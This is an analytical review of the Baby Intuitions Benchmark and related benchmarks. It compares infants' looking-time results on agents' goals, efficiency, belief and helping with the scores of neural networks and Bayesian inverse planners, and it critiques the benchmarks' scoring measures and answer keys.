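Unfamiliar graphics and testing over Zoom are unlikely to explain the four null results, because all six tasks look alike and infants passed the other two under the same conditions. Stojnić and colleagues look for the cause in what happens within each task.

Distraction by the new agent may explain the result of the new-agent task, but the obstacles in that task also change position between familiarization and test. They also move in the blocked-goal task, and the researchers offer two explanations for the result there. Infants may have been surprised that an object had become unreachable, which would make them look longer at the expected outcome. Or they may have taken the rearranged grid for a different place and not assumed that the agent would want the same thing there. Earlier work had found that 10-month-olds do not always carry an agent's goal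 over to a new setting.

This second explanation fits the wider pattern quite well. In the object-goal task, which infants passed, the grid stays the same. The obstacles change in the efficient-agent task, which infants also passed, but an observer who expects all agents to take short paths doesn't need to carry over anything she has learned about this particular agent. Rearranging the obstacles in the object-goal task and seeing whether the effect disappears would test the explanation directly. Stojnić and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

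In the key task, infants may not have understood the unfamiliar tool. Stojnić and colleagues suggest having the key or the object change colour on contact, since similar changes have helped younger infants make sense of puzzling actions. The earlier draft also raises the possibility that eight trials were too few for such a busy scene. Twenty-one infants habituated during familiarization, meaning their looking time fell to half its initial level. They then looked for 7.14 seconds when the agent went to the key for no reason and 5.25 seconds when it went straight to the object. The other 27 infants showed the opposite pattern, with 8.83 and 10.00 seconds. The researchers found no such split in the other five tasks. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it is better treated as an idea for a new experiment than as evidence that infants understood the key.

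### What the networks had learned

Gandhi and colleagues tested the networks on a held-back fifth of the training episodes and found that they had learned the four training tasks. The test tasks gave very different results. The table shows paired accuracy in per cent. It divides the key task into three versions and includes a comparison of efficient and inefficient agents that differs from the one infants saw.

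| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| New agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Efficient agent, both trips equally long in time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Same detour by an efficient and an inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Key, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Key, barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Key, barrier blocks the object in one of the two videos | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

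BC-MLP's 26.3% on object goals is more informative than a score near 50% would have been. A network that favored neither outcome would be right about half the time, and over 1,000 pairs, chance would rarely move its score more than three points from 50%. BC-MLP was wrong in almost three-quarters of the pairs, so it usually made its larger error when the agent went to its usual object in the new place. It had learned that the agent goes to a certain spot, and it generalized from that.

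The other two networks scored close to chance, although in about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. Because Gandhi and colleagues had balanced the distances so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther, a rule based on distance scores about 50%. A network's paired accuracy can therefore be at chance either because its predictions follow no pattern or because they follow one unrelated to what the test varies.

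Gandhi and colleagues were surprised by these failures, because the networks had handled preferences in training. They suspect the cause is the length of the agent's trips. In the training episodes with two objects, the agent reaches its choice almost at once, so the recurrent networks learn to summarise very short trials, but the test trials are longer. When Stojnić and colleagues trained new copies of the networks, BC-RNN also did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on that training task. BC-RNN may therefore have had trouble learning about preferences in the first place, before it had to apply what it had learned to a larger grid.

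The near-perfect efficiency scores are easier to explain, because the single-object episodes contain thousands of short paths around obstacles, and a network can predict the next step of such a path from the current frame without using the agent's history. The video network kept its accuracy when Gandhi and colleagues replaced the agents and objects with new ones (98.5% and 96.9% on two versions of the task). Its accuracy fell to 66.3% and 75.4% on 3D versions of the same scenes, so what it had learned about short paths depended partly on how the scene was drawn. The drop probably occurred because movement in depth is harder to predict pixel by pixel.

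Simple rules also account for the apparent successes on tasks that infants did not pass. The video network scored 74% on the blocked goal, but Stojnić and colleagues suggest that it had learned only that agents go to objects and that obstacles block them. The agent's destination is easy to predict when only one object is reachable. It is harder to predict when both are, so the error is larger regardless of which object the agent prefers. In the key task, a network that always predicts a straight trip to the object will do very well when there is no barrier. It should do worse when a barrier blocks the object, because the agent should then fetch the key. All three networks did do worse in that case.

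### The agent that makes needless detours

Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficient movement even from an agent that has moved inefficiently before, and that the networks do not. The data do not fully support the conclusion about infants, because infants who had watched an inefficient agent did not look reliably longer when it made another needless detour (p = .119). Stojnić and colleagues rely on a comparison with the efficient-agent task, but the effects in the two tasks did not differ significantly either (p = .484).

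A non-significant difference does not show that two effects are equal. Among the 45 infants that the earlier draft groups by task order, the unexpected detour added an average of about 2.6 seconds of looking when the agent had been efficient and about 1.5 seconds when it had not. The second figure lies between no effect and the full effect, and the sample is too small to determine which is closer to the truth. Stojnić and colleagues are more careful when they discuss the infants, suggesting that the scene may have prompted the expectation weakly or only in some infants, but they do not repeat this caution when they compare the infants with the networks.

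The same averages show a possible effect of order. Infants who saw the efficient agent first looked 3.6 seconds longer at its needless detour but only 0.4 seconds longer at the inefficient agent's. Infants who saw the inefficient agent first looked 1.5 seconds longer at the efficient agent's detour and 2.7 seconds longer at the inefficient agent's. Perhaps infants notice that an agent is inefficient more easily when they have already seen an efficient one. The researchers examined order only afterwards, and each group had fewer than 25 infants.

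Which account is right affects how the networks should be judged, because the standard for passing changed between the two papers. Gandhi and colleagues held that an observer should have no particular expectation about an inefficient agent, and they faulted the networks for expecting every agent to be efficient. The earlier draft by Stojnić and colleagues, which already contained the infant data, kept that prediction. The published paper allows for either response from infants, but faults the networks for not expecting efficiency from an agent that had acted inefficiently.

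The network results are also hard to reconcile. Gandhi and colleagues compared an efficient and an inefficient agent taking the same detour, and the two recurrent networks scored near chance, as if the agent's history made no difference. Stojnić and colleagues compared a short and a long path by the inefficient agent, and the networks' surprise was no higher for the long path. It should have been higher if the networks ignored history and predicted short paths for every agent. The two papers used different pairs of videos and different training runs, and either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone settles the infant and network results, this task is a poor basis for ranking machines.

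### A baseline that beats every network

Besides comparing the tasks one by one, Stojnić and colleagues calculated how closely each network matched the infants overall. Looking times are in seconds and network errors are not, so they first converted both into z-scores, which give the distance from the average in standard deviations. They then took the average z-score for the unexpected outcome in each task and combined the differences between infants and network:

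error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (network's z-score − infants' z-score)² ]

The sum covers the six tasks, and a lower value means a closer match. The video network had an error of 0.297, BC-RNN 0.319 and BC-MLP 0.492. A baseline that scores zero on every task, equivalent to an observer always equally surprised by both outcomes, had an error of only 0.143. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign of how little the networks resemble infants.

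The baseline's success is due at least as much to the measure. If the network's score is zero throughout, the formula contains only the infants' scores, so 0.143 is the typical size of the infants' effects. Those effects are small because looking times vary so much between infants and because four of the six tasks produced no reliable effect. Any network with strong expectations will therefore score far from the infants, even if its expectations are correct.

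If the infants scored 0.14 on every task and a network scored 0.50, the network would match the infants on which outcome is surprising in all six tasks, but its error would be 0.36, far worse than the baseline's 0.14. A network with the same score on every task would beat the baseline only if that score were between 0 and 0.28. Something similar happened in the efficient-agent task, where the networks matched the infants on the needless detour but distinguished the outcomes more sharply, which increased their error. A machine also does better on this measure if it has no expectation where infants showed none, even though the infants may have shown none only because a newcomer distracted them or they did not understand the key.

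The direction of surprise in each task is a safer basis for comparison than the overall error, which was an unplanned analysis. The networks clearly differed from infants on object goals. BC-MLP expected the opposite of what infants expect, and the other two networks had no preference for the familiar object, so the case against the networks holds without the overall error. The networks and infants did agree on the efficient agent.

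A fairer measure of overall fit would account for how well infants predict one another. Gandhi and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that no existing measure would give infants a score of 100%, since infant studies compare group averages. One could split the infants into two groups at random, calculate the error between them in the same way, and use the result as the best score a machine could reasonably achieve. The video network's error of 0.297 would be a poor match if the two groups differed by 0.1, but close to the best achievable if they differed by 0.25.

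## A video transformer and a graph network on the same benchmark

The first three networks tested on BIB learned its training episodes but failed its test of object goals. Either the episodes contain too little information to learn the task from, or these networks were unsuited to learning it. Two later teams trained different networks on the same episodes. One network scored 82.1% on object goals, where the best earlier score was 48.3%. The other scored at chance on object goals but did well on two tasks that the first one failed.

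### Three patches per frame

A recurrent network compresses everything it has seen into a running summary. A transformer can refer back to earlier material directly through attention, which compares items pair by pair and gives more weight to the relevant ones. That seems well suited to BIB, where the observer has to connect the test scene with what the agent did earlier. But attention takes a lot of computation on long videos. Researchers usually train video transformers on clips of seven to ten seconds, while a BIB episode can last two minutes.

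In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold (2023) reduce the computation needed by discarding most of each picture.

1. It reduces every frame to a grid of 21 × 21 patches and attaches each patch's position.
2. It keeps only the three patches per frame that have changed most since the previous frame. Little moves in BIB apart from the agent and the green barrier, so three are usually enough.
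3. It uses attention to relate the first frame of the test scene to the patches from each familiarization trial, and averages the results over the trials.
4. It relates the parts of this combined picture to one another, and then to what has happened so far in the test trial.
5. It predicts the agent's next position and, separately, the whole next frame.

Only the error in position counts towards the surprise score. Hein and Diepold added frame prediction because a transformer may not distinguish between agents unless its training encourages it to. To redraw the scene, the network must keep track of shapes and colours, and the addition improved its results on tasks such as object goals.

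The video transformer has about 772,000 adjustable parameters, fewer than either behavioural-cloning network, and it never receives the agent's moves as a separate input, so neither size nor extra information explains its better score on object goals. Attention is the most likely cause, although Hein and Diepold also changed several other things.

### Scores for both networks

The table gives paired accuracy in per cent and includes IRENE, the second team's network, for comparison. The video transformer's results on the separate versions of the efficiency and key tasks come from Hein and Diepold's earlier account of the same network, *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*.

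| Test | Video transformer, mean error | Video transformer, largest error | IRENE, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | 82.1 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| New agent | 49.1 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Blocked goal | 89.8 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient agent, familiar path now too long | 97.3 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficient agent, both trips equally long in time | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Same detour by an efficient and an inefficient agent | 29.5 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
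| Key, no barrier | 98.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Key, barrier out of the way | 96.9 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Key, barrier blocks the object in one of the two videos | 82.1 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

Unlike the first networks, the video transformer did better on most tasks when scored by mean error than by largest error, so Hein and Diepold reported both. Switching between the two measures hardly changes the result for object goals, but it changes the result in the last row by 18 points.

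### What the video transformer relied on

An 82.1% score on object goals rules out the simple strategies that the first networks had followed, predicting that the agent would go where it had gone before or to the nearer object.

To find out what the network used, Hein and Diepold gave it a single familiarization trial and removed one patch at a time. In 52.6% of cases, the patch that mattered most came from the trial's last two frames. This may be partly due to the design, because the toys don't move and so mostly drop out of the selected patches until the agent reaches one. The patches from the end of the trip then show which toy it reached. Relying on them is reasonable, but the network may have learned only to link an agent with the last thing it touched. Nobody has reported testing the video transformer with the control scenes that answer the same objection to the infant studies.

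The network did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight. A Bayesian observer would treat repeated choices as further evidence, since a single trip could be a fluke. But agents in BIB's training episodes never change their goals, so training on them doesn't teach a network to treat one trip as weak evidence.

The new-agent task went no better than before. An observer who assumed that every agent wants the ball would be equally surprised to see the newcomer or the original agent go to the other object, and would score 50%. The training episodes do nothing to discourage that assumption, because when a new agent takes over in them, it goes to the same single object as its predecessor. The network also seems to have trouble registering the newcomer at all. In 27.9% of cases its predicted frame showed the old agent where the video showed the new one. (The text of both papers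 places this mistake in the unexpected outcome, but the newcomer appears only in the expected one, as their pictures show.)

On the blocked-goal task, Hein and Diepold used entropy to measure the network's uncertainty about the agent's final position. Entropy is higher when a prediction is spread more evenly over several possibilities. It averaged 1.47 when both objects were reachable and 1.10 when obstacles enclosed the agent's usual goal. With only one object in the scene, it was 0.58. So the network was still undecided when only one object could be reached, and the high score of 89.8% reflects less doubt rather than a firm prediction.

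### How a right answer can rest on a wrong reason

The key task shows the problem most clearly. Scored by mean error, the video transformer was right in 92.6% of pairs overall, far more than any earlier network, but its predicted frames suggest it had not learned what the key does. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, before the agent had collected it. It often predicted that the green barrier would vanish towards the end, although no one had used the key. In 47% of cases it placed the agent's first step at least partly on the key, even though the key was usually far away.

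All three mistakes make sense given the training episodes, in which the key lies right beside the agent, the agent picks it up at once, and the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches the object. The network had apparently learned when things disappear but not why. When Hein and Diepold removed patches from the test trial, those showing the agent's first and last steps usually made the most difference, which fits this explanation.

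Paired accuracy can miss such mistakes because it depends only on which of two errors is larger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the network wrongly expects the agent to start on the key, giving an error of 0.60 on the first frame of both videos. Over the next nine frames, its error is 0.02 per frame if the agent heads for the object and 0.05 if it heads for the key. The mean errors are 0.078 and 0.105, so the pair counts as correct. If the pair were scored by largest error, the videos would tie at 0.60 and a trivial difference would decide the result. Something like this may explain why the score for the blocking barrier drops from 82.1% to 64.2% when the largest error replaces the mean.

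Hein and Diepold also looked for more favourable evidence inside the network. They trained simple linear models to read the positions of agents, goals, keys and locks from its internal activity, and these worked better on the deeper layers. They conclude that the network had learned to track these categories without anyone defining them. The evidence for keys and locks is weaker than it seems, because the agent waits at the lock while the barrier disappears, so a model that can locate the agent can often locate the key and lock too. The test also can't show that the network uses this information when it predicts.

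### A graph in place of pixels

The second team, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), introduced IRENE (Intuitive Reasoning Network) in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. Every BIB video comes with a data file that describes the layout of the grid, and IRENE takes its input from these files instead of from the pixels. This input is a symbolic state, a list of the objects in a scene with their types and positions, so IRENE has much less visual processing to do than the first team's network.

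For each frame, a program turns the list into a graph. Every item on the grid becomes a node labelled with its type, position, colour and shape, so the network doesn't have to infer which shape is the agent. Links between nodes record spatial relations, both local ("directly to the left of") and remote ("somewhere to the left of"). A graph neural network then updates each node with information from the nodes it is linked to, and averages all the nodes into one description of the frame. A transformer combines these descriptions with the agent's moves to summarise each familiarization trial. IRENE averages the eight summaries, combines the result with the current test frame and predicts the agent's next position.

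Bortoletto and colleagues claim improvements of up to 48.9%. This is the relative improvement on the new-agent task, where IRENE scored 74.9% and the video network 50.3%, a difference of 24.6 percentage points. They take this to mean that IRENE associates preferences with particular agents.

IRENE's 48.5% on object goals makes that claim puzzling. If the network doesn't predict that an agent will stick to its usual object, it shouldn't make larger prediction errors when that agent abandons the object than when a new agent ignores it. A charitable explanation is that the objects move during familiarization in the new-agent task but stay put in the object-goal task, and IRENE might need to see the object move to distinguish a preference for the object from a preference for its location. But IRENE might also make smaller errors whenever a new agent appears, whatever that agent does.

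Showing both agents going to the *usual* object would separate these explanations. A network that had tied the preference to the first agent should make a larger error on the newcomer, while one that made smaller errors on newcomers in general would again make a smaller one. Gandhi and colleagues designed the task to include both of these outcomes, but Bortoletto and colleagues give only a single score for it.

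Their own experiments with altered versions of IRENE lend some support to the less charitable answer. One version received only the local relations, which left many nodes, including the agent's, cut off from the rest of the scene. It scored 98.2% on the new-agent task and 99.7% on telling an efficient agent from an inefficient one, better than the full network on both. Yet it scored only 31.7% when an efficient agent took a familiar path that had become needlessly long, because it usually rated the short path as more surprising. A network that makes this error can't be using an expectation of efficiency to tell the two agents apart. The full IRENE does predict short paths, so it may work differently, but a near-perfect score on either task is possible without the understanding the task is meant to test.

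Bortoletto and colleagues also replaced the transformer with a recurrent network. Scores on these two tasks fell to chance, while most of the others barely changed. This helps explain why the recurrent networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested earlier had scored near chance on both.

### Taking training tasks away

Bortoletto and colleagues then trained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks, fifteen in all. Its score on the new-agent task fell to about 50% when training left out either the episodes in which a new agent takes over or those in which an agent chooses between two objects. Training on just these two tasks gave a score about six points higher than training on all four. IRENE seems to have combined what it learned from each task, but the result was fragile, because adding the episodes involving a key brought the score back down to chance.

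Oddly, leaving the episodes with keys out of training raised IRENE's average on the key task from 71.5% to 80.4%. The highest average, about 87%, came from training only on episodes in which an agent crosses the grid to a single object, with no keys, locks or green barriers. Bortoletto and colleagues explain that a network not trained on barriers predicts a direct trip to the object, which is correct in two of the three versions of the task. By their account, IRENE trained on all the episodes does worse on those two versions because it relies less on this shortcut.

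The remaining version, in which the barrier blocks the object in one of the two videos, is a better measure of what a network learns from the key episodes. IRENE scored between 82% and 85% on it whenever its training included those episodes and at most 76% otherwise, so it did learn something from them. But it reached 76% after training on single-object episodes alone, which means a network can get most of the way from chance to IRENE's 83.5% without any experience of keys.

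IRENE did not score above chance on object goals with any combination of training tasks, even though its input listed the objects and labelled the agent. The video transformer scored 82.1% after training on the same episodes, so the episodes contain enough information for a network to learn to favour the object over the place.

### Two verdicts on the inefficient agent

In BIB's test of inefficient agents, two agents take the same needless detour, one that previously moved efficiently and one that never did. A model is scored correct if its surprise is higher for the previously efficient agent. By that standard, the video transformer clearly fails, at 29.5%, and IRENE succeeds, at 85.7%. Yet both teams claim that their network resembles the infants Stojnić and colleagues tested. Hein and Diepold argue that the transformer's low score is closer to infants' intuitions, because infants attributed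 rational action to both kinds of agent. Bortoletto and colleagues report that this is the task on which IRENE's surprise comes closest to infants' looking times.

The infant data support neither claim well. The infants' result on inefficient agents was inconclusive, and it came from a different pair of videos, in which the same agent took a short path and a long one. If infants do expect the same of both agents, they should be equally surprised by both detours in BIB's pair, and a model that matched them would score 50%. BIB's original video network, at 50.1%, would then be the best match.

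The size of the network's surprise supports Hein and Diepold's case better than its score does. The two kinds of familiarization produced different activity in the network's lowest layers, but the difference had almost disappeared in the higher ones. On average, the network's surprise was almost the same for the two agents. Its error was slightly larger for the inefficient one, probably because no such agent appears in the training episodes. This difference was small but frequent, which resulted in a paired accuracy of 29.5%.

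IRENE's training did not include any inefficient agents either. The two test videos show the same detour, so only the familiarization trials can make the errors differ, and any consistent effect they have will move the score above or below 50%. The score alone doesn't show whether IRENE predicted more detours because this agent had taken them before, or whether its summary of an unfamiliar kind of agent just happened to lower the error.

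BIB averages the contested inefficient-agent test with the two efficient-agent tests, and IRENE leads the video transformer on that average by 94.7% to 77.1%. On the two uncontested tests, the models are less than one point apart. IRENE would lose nearly all of its lead if BIB reported the inefficient-agent test separately until someone shows infants the pair of videos that the networks saw.

Newer networks have not helped settle the matter. A brief search in October 2026 found none that researchers had tested on BIB in 2025 or 2026, though it may have missed some.

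## Telling agents from objects and tracking several agents

In BIB, every shape that sets off across the grid is an agent, so a network never has to work out which things can have goals. Most scenes also contain only one agent at a time. Li, Yasuda and colleagues, who include two of BIB's designers, dropped both simplifications in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024). Their eight new tasks use the same kind of grid world and form four pairs, on agency, imitation, belief and helping. Each task has 1,000 episodes in BIB's test format.

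### A shape that starts itself and a shape that gets pushed

The agency pair is the toy swap with the added question of whether the moving shape is an agent. The grid contains two target objects and a spinner that turns constantly in place.

1. In the agent condition, a shape rests a short distance from the spinner and sets off by itself. In the object condition, the shape moves only after it touches the spinner.
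2. In both conditions, the shape travels until it hits one of the targets. It hits the same target, on the same side of the grid, in every familiarization trial.
3. The targets swap places.
4. At test, a grey square hides the shape's starting point and any contact with the spinner. The shape comes out from behind the square and goes either to the familiar target in its new place or to the other target in the old place.

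An observer who saw the shape start by itself should expect it to go to the familiar target. If the shape moved only when something hit it, the observer has no reason to think it wants either target. In the object condition, Li and colleagues therefore count the trip to the old place as the expected outcome instead, at least relative to the agent condition. The grey square hides the cause of the movement at test, so the observer has to remember that cause from familiarization.

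Comparing the two conditions exposes simple pattern matching. A network that always predicts the old path would score 0% in the agent condition and 100% in the object condition. A network that only links a shape with the last thing it touched, as the video transformer may have done on BIB, would get the opposite scores. Both would average 50%. To do better, a network has to respond to the difference in how the shape started moving.

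The reversed key makes the object condition hard to interpret by itself, though. An observer who thinks a pushed shape has no preference may have no expectation about where it will go next. Woodward's infants did not look longer when an inanimate object switched to the other toy. A machine that behaved like these infants would score near 100% in the agent condition and near 50% in the object condition, averaging about 75%.

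### Imitators, witnesses and helpers

In the imitation pair, an agent first approaches one of two others, which suggests that the two are affiliated. At test, each of the other agents moves in a distinctive pattern, and the first agent copies one of them. In the social version, the expected outcome is that it copies the agent it approached. In the instrumental version, the same movement could also be an efficient trip to a new object, so it is weaker evidence of a social motive. Li and colleagues apparently reverse the key for this pair too.

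The true-belief and false-belief tasks take place in two rooms, with screens that can block an agent's view. During familiarization, the agent always finds its goal object in the same room. At test, a second agent moves the object to the other room. In the true-belief task, the first agent watches the move, so it should search the new room. In the false-belief task, it is away during the move, so it should search the original room.

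In the helping task, a barrier keeps an agent from its goal until a helper removes the barrier, while a bystander does nothing. In the hindering task, a hinderer moves a barrier into the agent's path, and a bystander again does nothing. In both tasks, the goal and the barrier are then removed, and the agent approaches one of the other two agents. It should prefer the helper to the bystander, and the bystander to the hinderer. A network that expected agents to approach whoever had moved would pass the helping task and fail the hindering task.

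### A network that draws the next frame

The baseline is a transformer trained to predict the next frame of a video. It receives one familiarization event, chosen at random from the eight, and the frames of the test event so far. Attention relates the test frames to one another and then to the familiarization event. The surprise score is the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one, averaged over all pixels.

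Li and colleagues trained it on BIB's training tasks and twelve new ones, all of which end in the expected way. The new tasks teach separate pieces of knowledge, for example that agents prefer particular objects, or that an object moves when a spinner touches it and stops when it hits a wall. None of them shows an agent crossing the grid to one of two possible goals, so the network has to combine what it has learned. After training, its error on validation videos was 0.00055. Successive frames differed by an average of 0.0026, so the network did far better than copying the previous frame would have.

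Its paired accuracy on BIB was uneven.

| BIB test | Baseline transformer (%) |
|---|---|
| Object goal | 73.7 |
| New agent | 50.2 |
| Blocked goal | 78.9 |
| Efficient agent, familiar path now too long | 96.0 |
| Efficient agent, both trips equally long in time | 99.9 |
| Same detour by an efficient and an inefficient agent | 80.4 |
| Key, no barrier | 97.9 |
| Key, barrier out of the way | 57.3 |
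| Key, barrier blocks the object in one of the two videos | 21.4 |

Li and colleagues say that their model did better on BIB than earlier networks that learn from data. It beat the three original networks on object goals, but Hein and Diepold's video transformer scored higher than Li's model on object goals, the blocked goal and all three key tests. The baseline has the advantage of working from pixels alone, without the agents' coordinates.

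The 21.4% result is fairly clearly due to the network drawing the green barrier fading before the agent had reached the lock. Li and colleagues think the network had linked the fading to the number of frames that had passed, which no longer works when the agent has to travel farther to the key. Hein and Diepold's network made much the same mistake.

### Scores on the eight tasks

| Task | Expected outcome | Baseline transformer (%) |
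|---|---|---|
| Agency, shape starts itself | It goes to the familiar target in its new place | 40.8 |
| Agency, shape gets pushed | It goes to the other target in the old place | 53.5 |
| Imitation, social | The agent copies the one it approached | 38.6 |
| Imitation, instrumental | The agent copies the other one | 50.2 |
| True belief | The agent searches the new room | 97.5 |
| False belief | The agent searches the old room | 2.4 |
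| Helping | The agent approaches the helper | 60.7 |
| Hindering | The agent approaches the bystander | 58.3 |

On the agency pair, the network favoured the familiar target in 40.8% of cases when the shape had started moving on its own and in 46.5% when the spinner had pushed it. A network that distinguished agents from objects would have favoured the familiar target more often for the self-starting shape. The same network scored 73.7% on BIB's object goals, so whatever it used on that task did not transfer to a scene with a spinner and a grey square.

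The simplest explanation for the two belief scores, 97.5% and 2.4%, is that the network expects agents to go wherever the object really is. The tasks come in pairs because someone who saw only the 97.5% might conclude that the network keeps track of what agents know. Li and colleagues can't tell whether it fails to represent false beliefs or doesn't understand that a screen blocks an agent's view. BIB's training set may also encourage the error, since it contains thousands of episodes in which an agent goes straight to the only object on the grid.

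Helping and hindering are the only pair on which the network averaged clearly above 50%, and Li and colleagues suspect that its scores understate what it learned. In one hindering video, it correctly drew the agent next to the bystander, but at the upper corner instead of the lower one, where the agent's path would have ended. They attribute this to the training videos about hindering, in which the main agent always starts near the top of the grid. Pixel error barely separates a near miss like this from a large one, because it is about the same whether a shape is drawn entirely beside its true position or on the far side of the grid. This is only one example, so it would help to count how often the network drew the agent nearer the correct partner.

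The random choice of familiarization event may also have lowered the network's scores. Some events in the helping and hindering tasks show only an agent going to its goal, with no barrier, so they don't show who helps or hinders. If half the events were like that, even a perfect reasoner who saw one event per episode would have to guess half the time and score 75%. Li and colleagues don't give the actual proportion. In the agency pair, every familiarization event shows how the shape started, so the random choice can't explain the low scores there.

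Li and colleagues' transformer appears to be the only model with published scores on the eight tasks. They did not run the earlier models, several of which predict the position of just one agent.

### Where the answer keys come from

A low score shows that a machine differs from infants only if infants would give the answer marked correct. There is good evidence that they would for the self-starting shape. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) found in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* that even 5-month-olds attribute a goal to a box that moves by itself.

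It is less certain whether infants would attribute a goal to the pushed shape. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, Huang, He and Chiang (2025) showed 48 infants a circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle on its way to a toy. For some infants the circle launched itself, and for others a rod launched it. After the toy moved and a new one took its place, both groups looked longer when the circle went to the new toy. Infants can therefore attribute a goal to something that another object set in motion. But a circle that clears an obstacle every time looks purposeful however it starts, whereas the benchmark's shape travels until it hits something. Infants might not see a goal in that motion, and showing them the benchmark's videos would settle the question.

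Members of the same group have collected infant data on imitation. *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts* (Yasuda, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted a task from *Human infants’ understanding of social imitation* (Powell and Spelke, 2017), which tested infants of about four to five months. In the 2025 study, 15-month-olds watched a shape move in the same way as one of two others. They looked longer when the imitator then approached the shape it had not copied than when it approached the one it had (p = .001). Their looking times did not differ significantly when the imitator's movement also took it around an obstacle to an object that changed colour on contact (p = .713). The difference between the two conditions was significant (p = .038).

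The colour change might have distracted the infants, so in a second experiment without an object goal, the researchers had the imitator itself change colour. A new group of 32 infants again looked longer when the imitator approached the shape it had not copied (p = .006). The researchers excluded another 29 sessions from that experiment, which is a lot, but the person who decided on exclusions did not know how the infants had performed.

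These results support the contrast behind the imitation pair, but the benchmark reverses the order of events. Infants saw the imitation first and had to predict whom the imitator would approach, while the benchmark shows the approach first and tests the imitation. An infant might make one inference and not the other. The instrumental result also gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, so an infant-like observer would score about the same as the baseline's 50.2% on that task. The baseline's 38.6% on the social task is harder to reconcile with infant-like behavior.

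The false-belief answer key depends on infant findings that several laboratories have failed to replicate, though there is also favourable evidence. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers preferred an agent who opened the box where it had last seen the toy someone wanted, even though the toy had since moved. The toddlers seem to have judged the agent by its intention. However, the study measured whom toddlers liked, while the benchmark tests where an observer expects an agent to search.

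To support their helping and hindering tasks, Li and colleagues cite infants' preference for helpers, which the 37-laboratory ManyBabies study did not find. The tasks, however, test whether the observer expects the *helped agent* to prefer its helper. An infant could expect this without preferring the helper herself, so the failed replication weakens the case for the tasks' expected answers but does not refute them. The older studies are also hard to interpret. Woo notes that the character who received help sometimes showed pleasure only in the helping scenes, and that helpers sometimes imitated it or moved in time with it. Infants may therefore have preferred the more sociable character.

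*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* provides more direct evidence, using scenes much like the benchmark's in which a helper removes an obstacle from another agent's path. Twelve-month-olds gave no sign of understanding the helper's action as meant to benefit the other agent. In a control experiment with the same familiarization scenes, however, 24 infants looked longer when the helped agent took a needless detour, so they had evidently attributed a goal to that agent.

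An adult would expect the agent in the false-belief task to search the old room, regardless of what infants expect, so the baseline's 2.4% is a failure by adult standards. But because the infant findings are disputed, it is uncertain whether the network lacks something infants have. If children acquire these expectations only after years of living with other people, a network trained on simple videos may fail because it lacks experience rather than an infant's inductive biases.

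### Adults as the standard

Researchers can also test machines on social scenes by comparing them with adults, who can report what they think the agents are doing. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 animations of two shapes that push, carry and chase. The agents differ in size and strength, obstacles block their way, and each agent has one of 36 possible goals. For 100 test videos, 200 adults judged each agent's goal and whether the two were friendly, neutral or adversarial. Their judgments matched the agents' programmed goals 78% of the time and the relationships 89% of the time.

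The researchers' own model, SIMPLE, is an inverse planner with a physics engine. It proposes goals, a relationship and a strength for each agent, simulates the resulting paths, and compares them with the real ones. It then revises its proposals, concentrating on the parts of the video where the two differ. SIMPLE's judgements of goals correlated with those of adults at 0.82. Every alternative stayed below 0.6, including a graph network called SocialGNN, Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and an inverse planner without physics.

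SocialGNN and SIMPLE differed most on scenes in which two agents wanted to move the same object to different places. SocialGNN misclassified the relationship in all of them, often labelling the agents as collaborating, probably because two agents pulling on one object move much like two agents carrying it together. SIMPLE classified the relationship correctly in 91% of these scenes, since a shared destination would not produce such jerky movement. But it identified the agents' goals only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for adults, and often confused a rival who wanted the object with one who only wanted to get in the way.

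SIMPLE has an advantage in this comparison because software planned the agents' actions and a physics simulation moved them, much as the model assumes. Li and colleagues had warned that structured Bayesian models do well on artificial benchmarks built on similar assumptions but may do worse on real scenes. Ying and colleagues partly answer this concern with videos in which people controlled the agents. Viewers rated the behaviour about equally human-like whether people or software controlled the agents (4.06 and 3.98 out of 5). Ying and colleagues did not report how well SIMPLE interprets the human-controlled videos, which would be a more direct test.

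## A Bayesian inverse planner on the infant benchmark

An earlier inverse planner than SIMPLE had also beaten neural networks at interpreting animated shapes. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied the planner to BIB and reported paired accuracies between 94.9% and 99.7% on every test. It scored 99.7% on object goals, where the first three networks had scored at chance or below. The researchers wrote assumptions about agents into the planner, whereas the networks had to learn how agents behave from thousands of training episodes.

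The model is "hierarchical" because it makes inferences at two levels. It infers where the agent is heading on each trip, and it combines evidence across trips to infer what kind of agent it is. The familiarization trials are meant to provide the evidence for this second inference.

### From a preference to a path

To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an inverse planner first needs a model of how goals produce behaviour.

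1. The agent has a preference, which gives the probability that it will choose each object. Another agent has its own preference.
2. The agent also has an efficiency, β, which again can differ from one agent to the next.
3. At the start of a trial, the agent drops any object it cannot reach and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If it would normally choose blue 90% of the time and red 10%, and walls now enclose the blue object, it will choose red.
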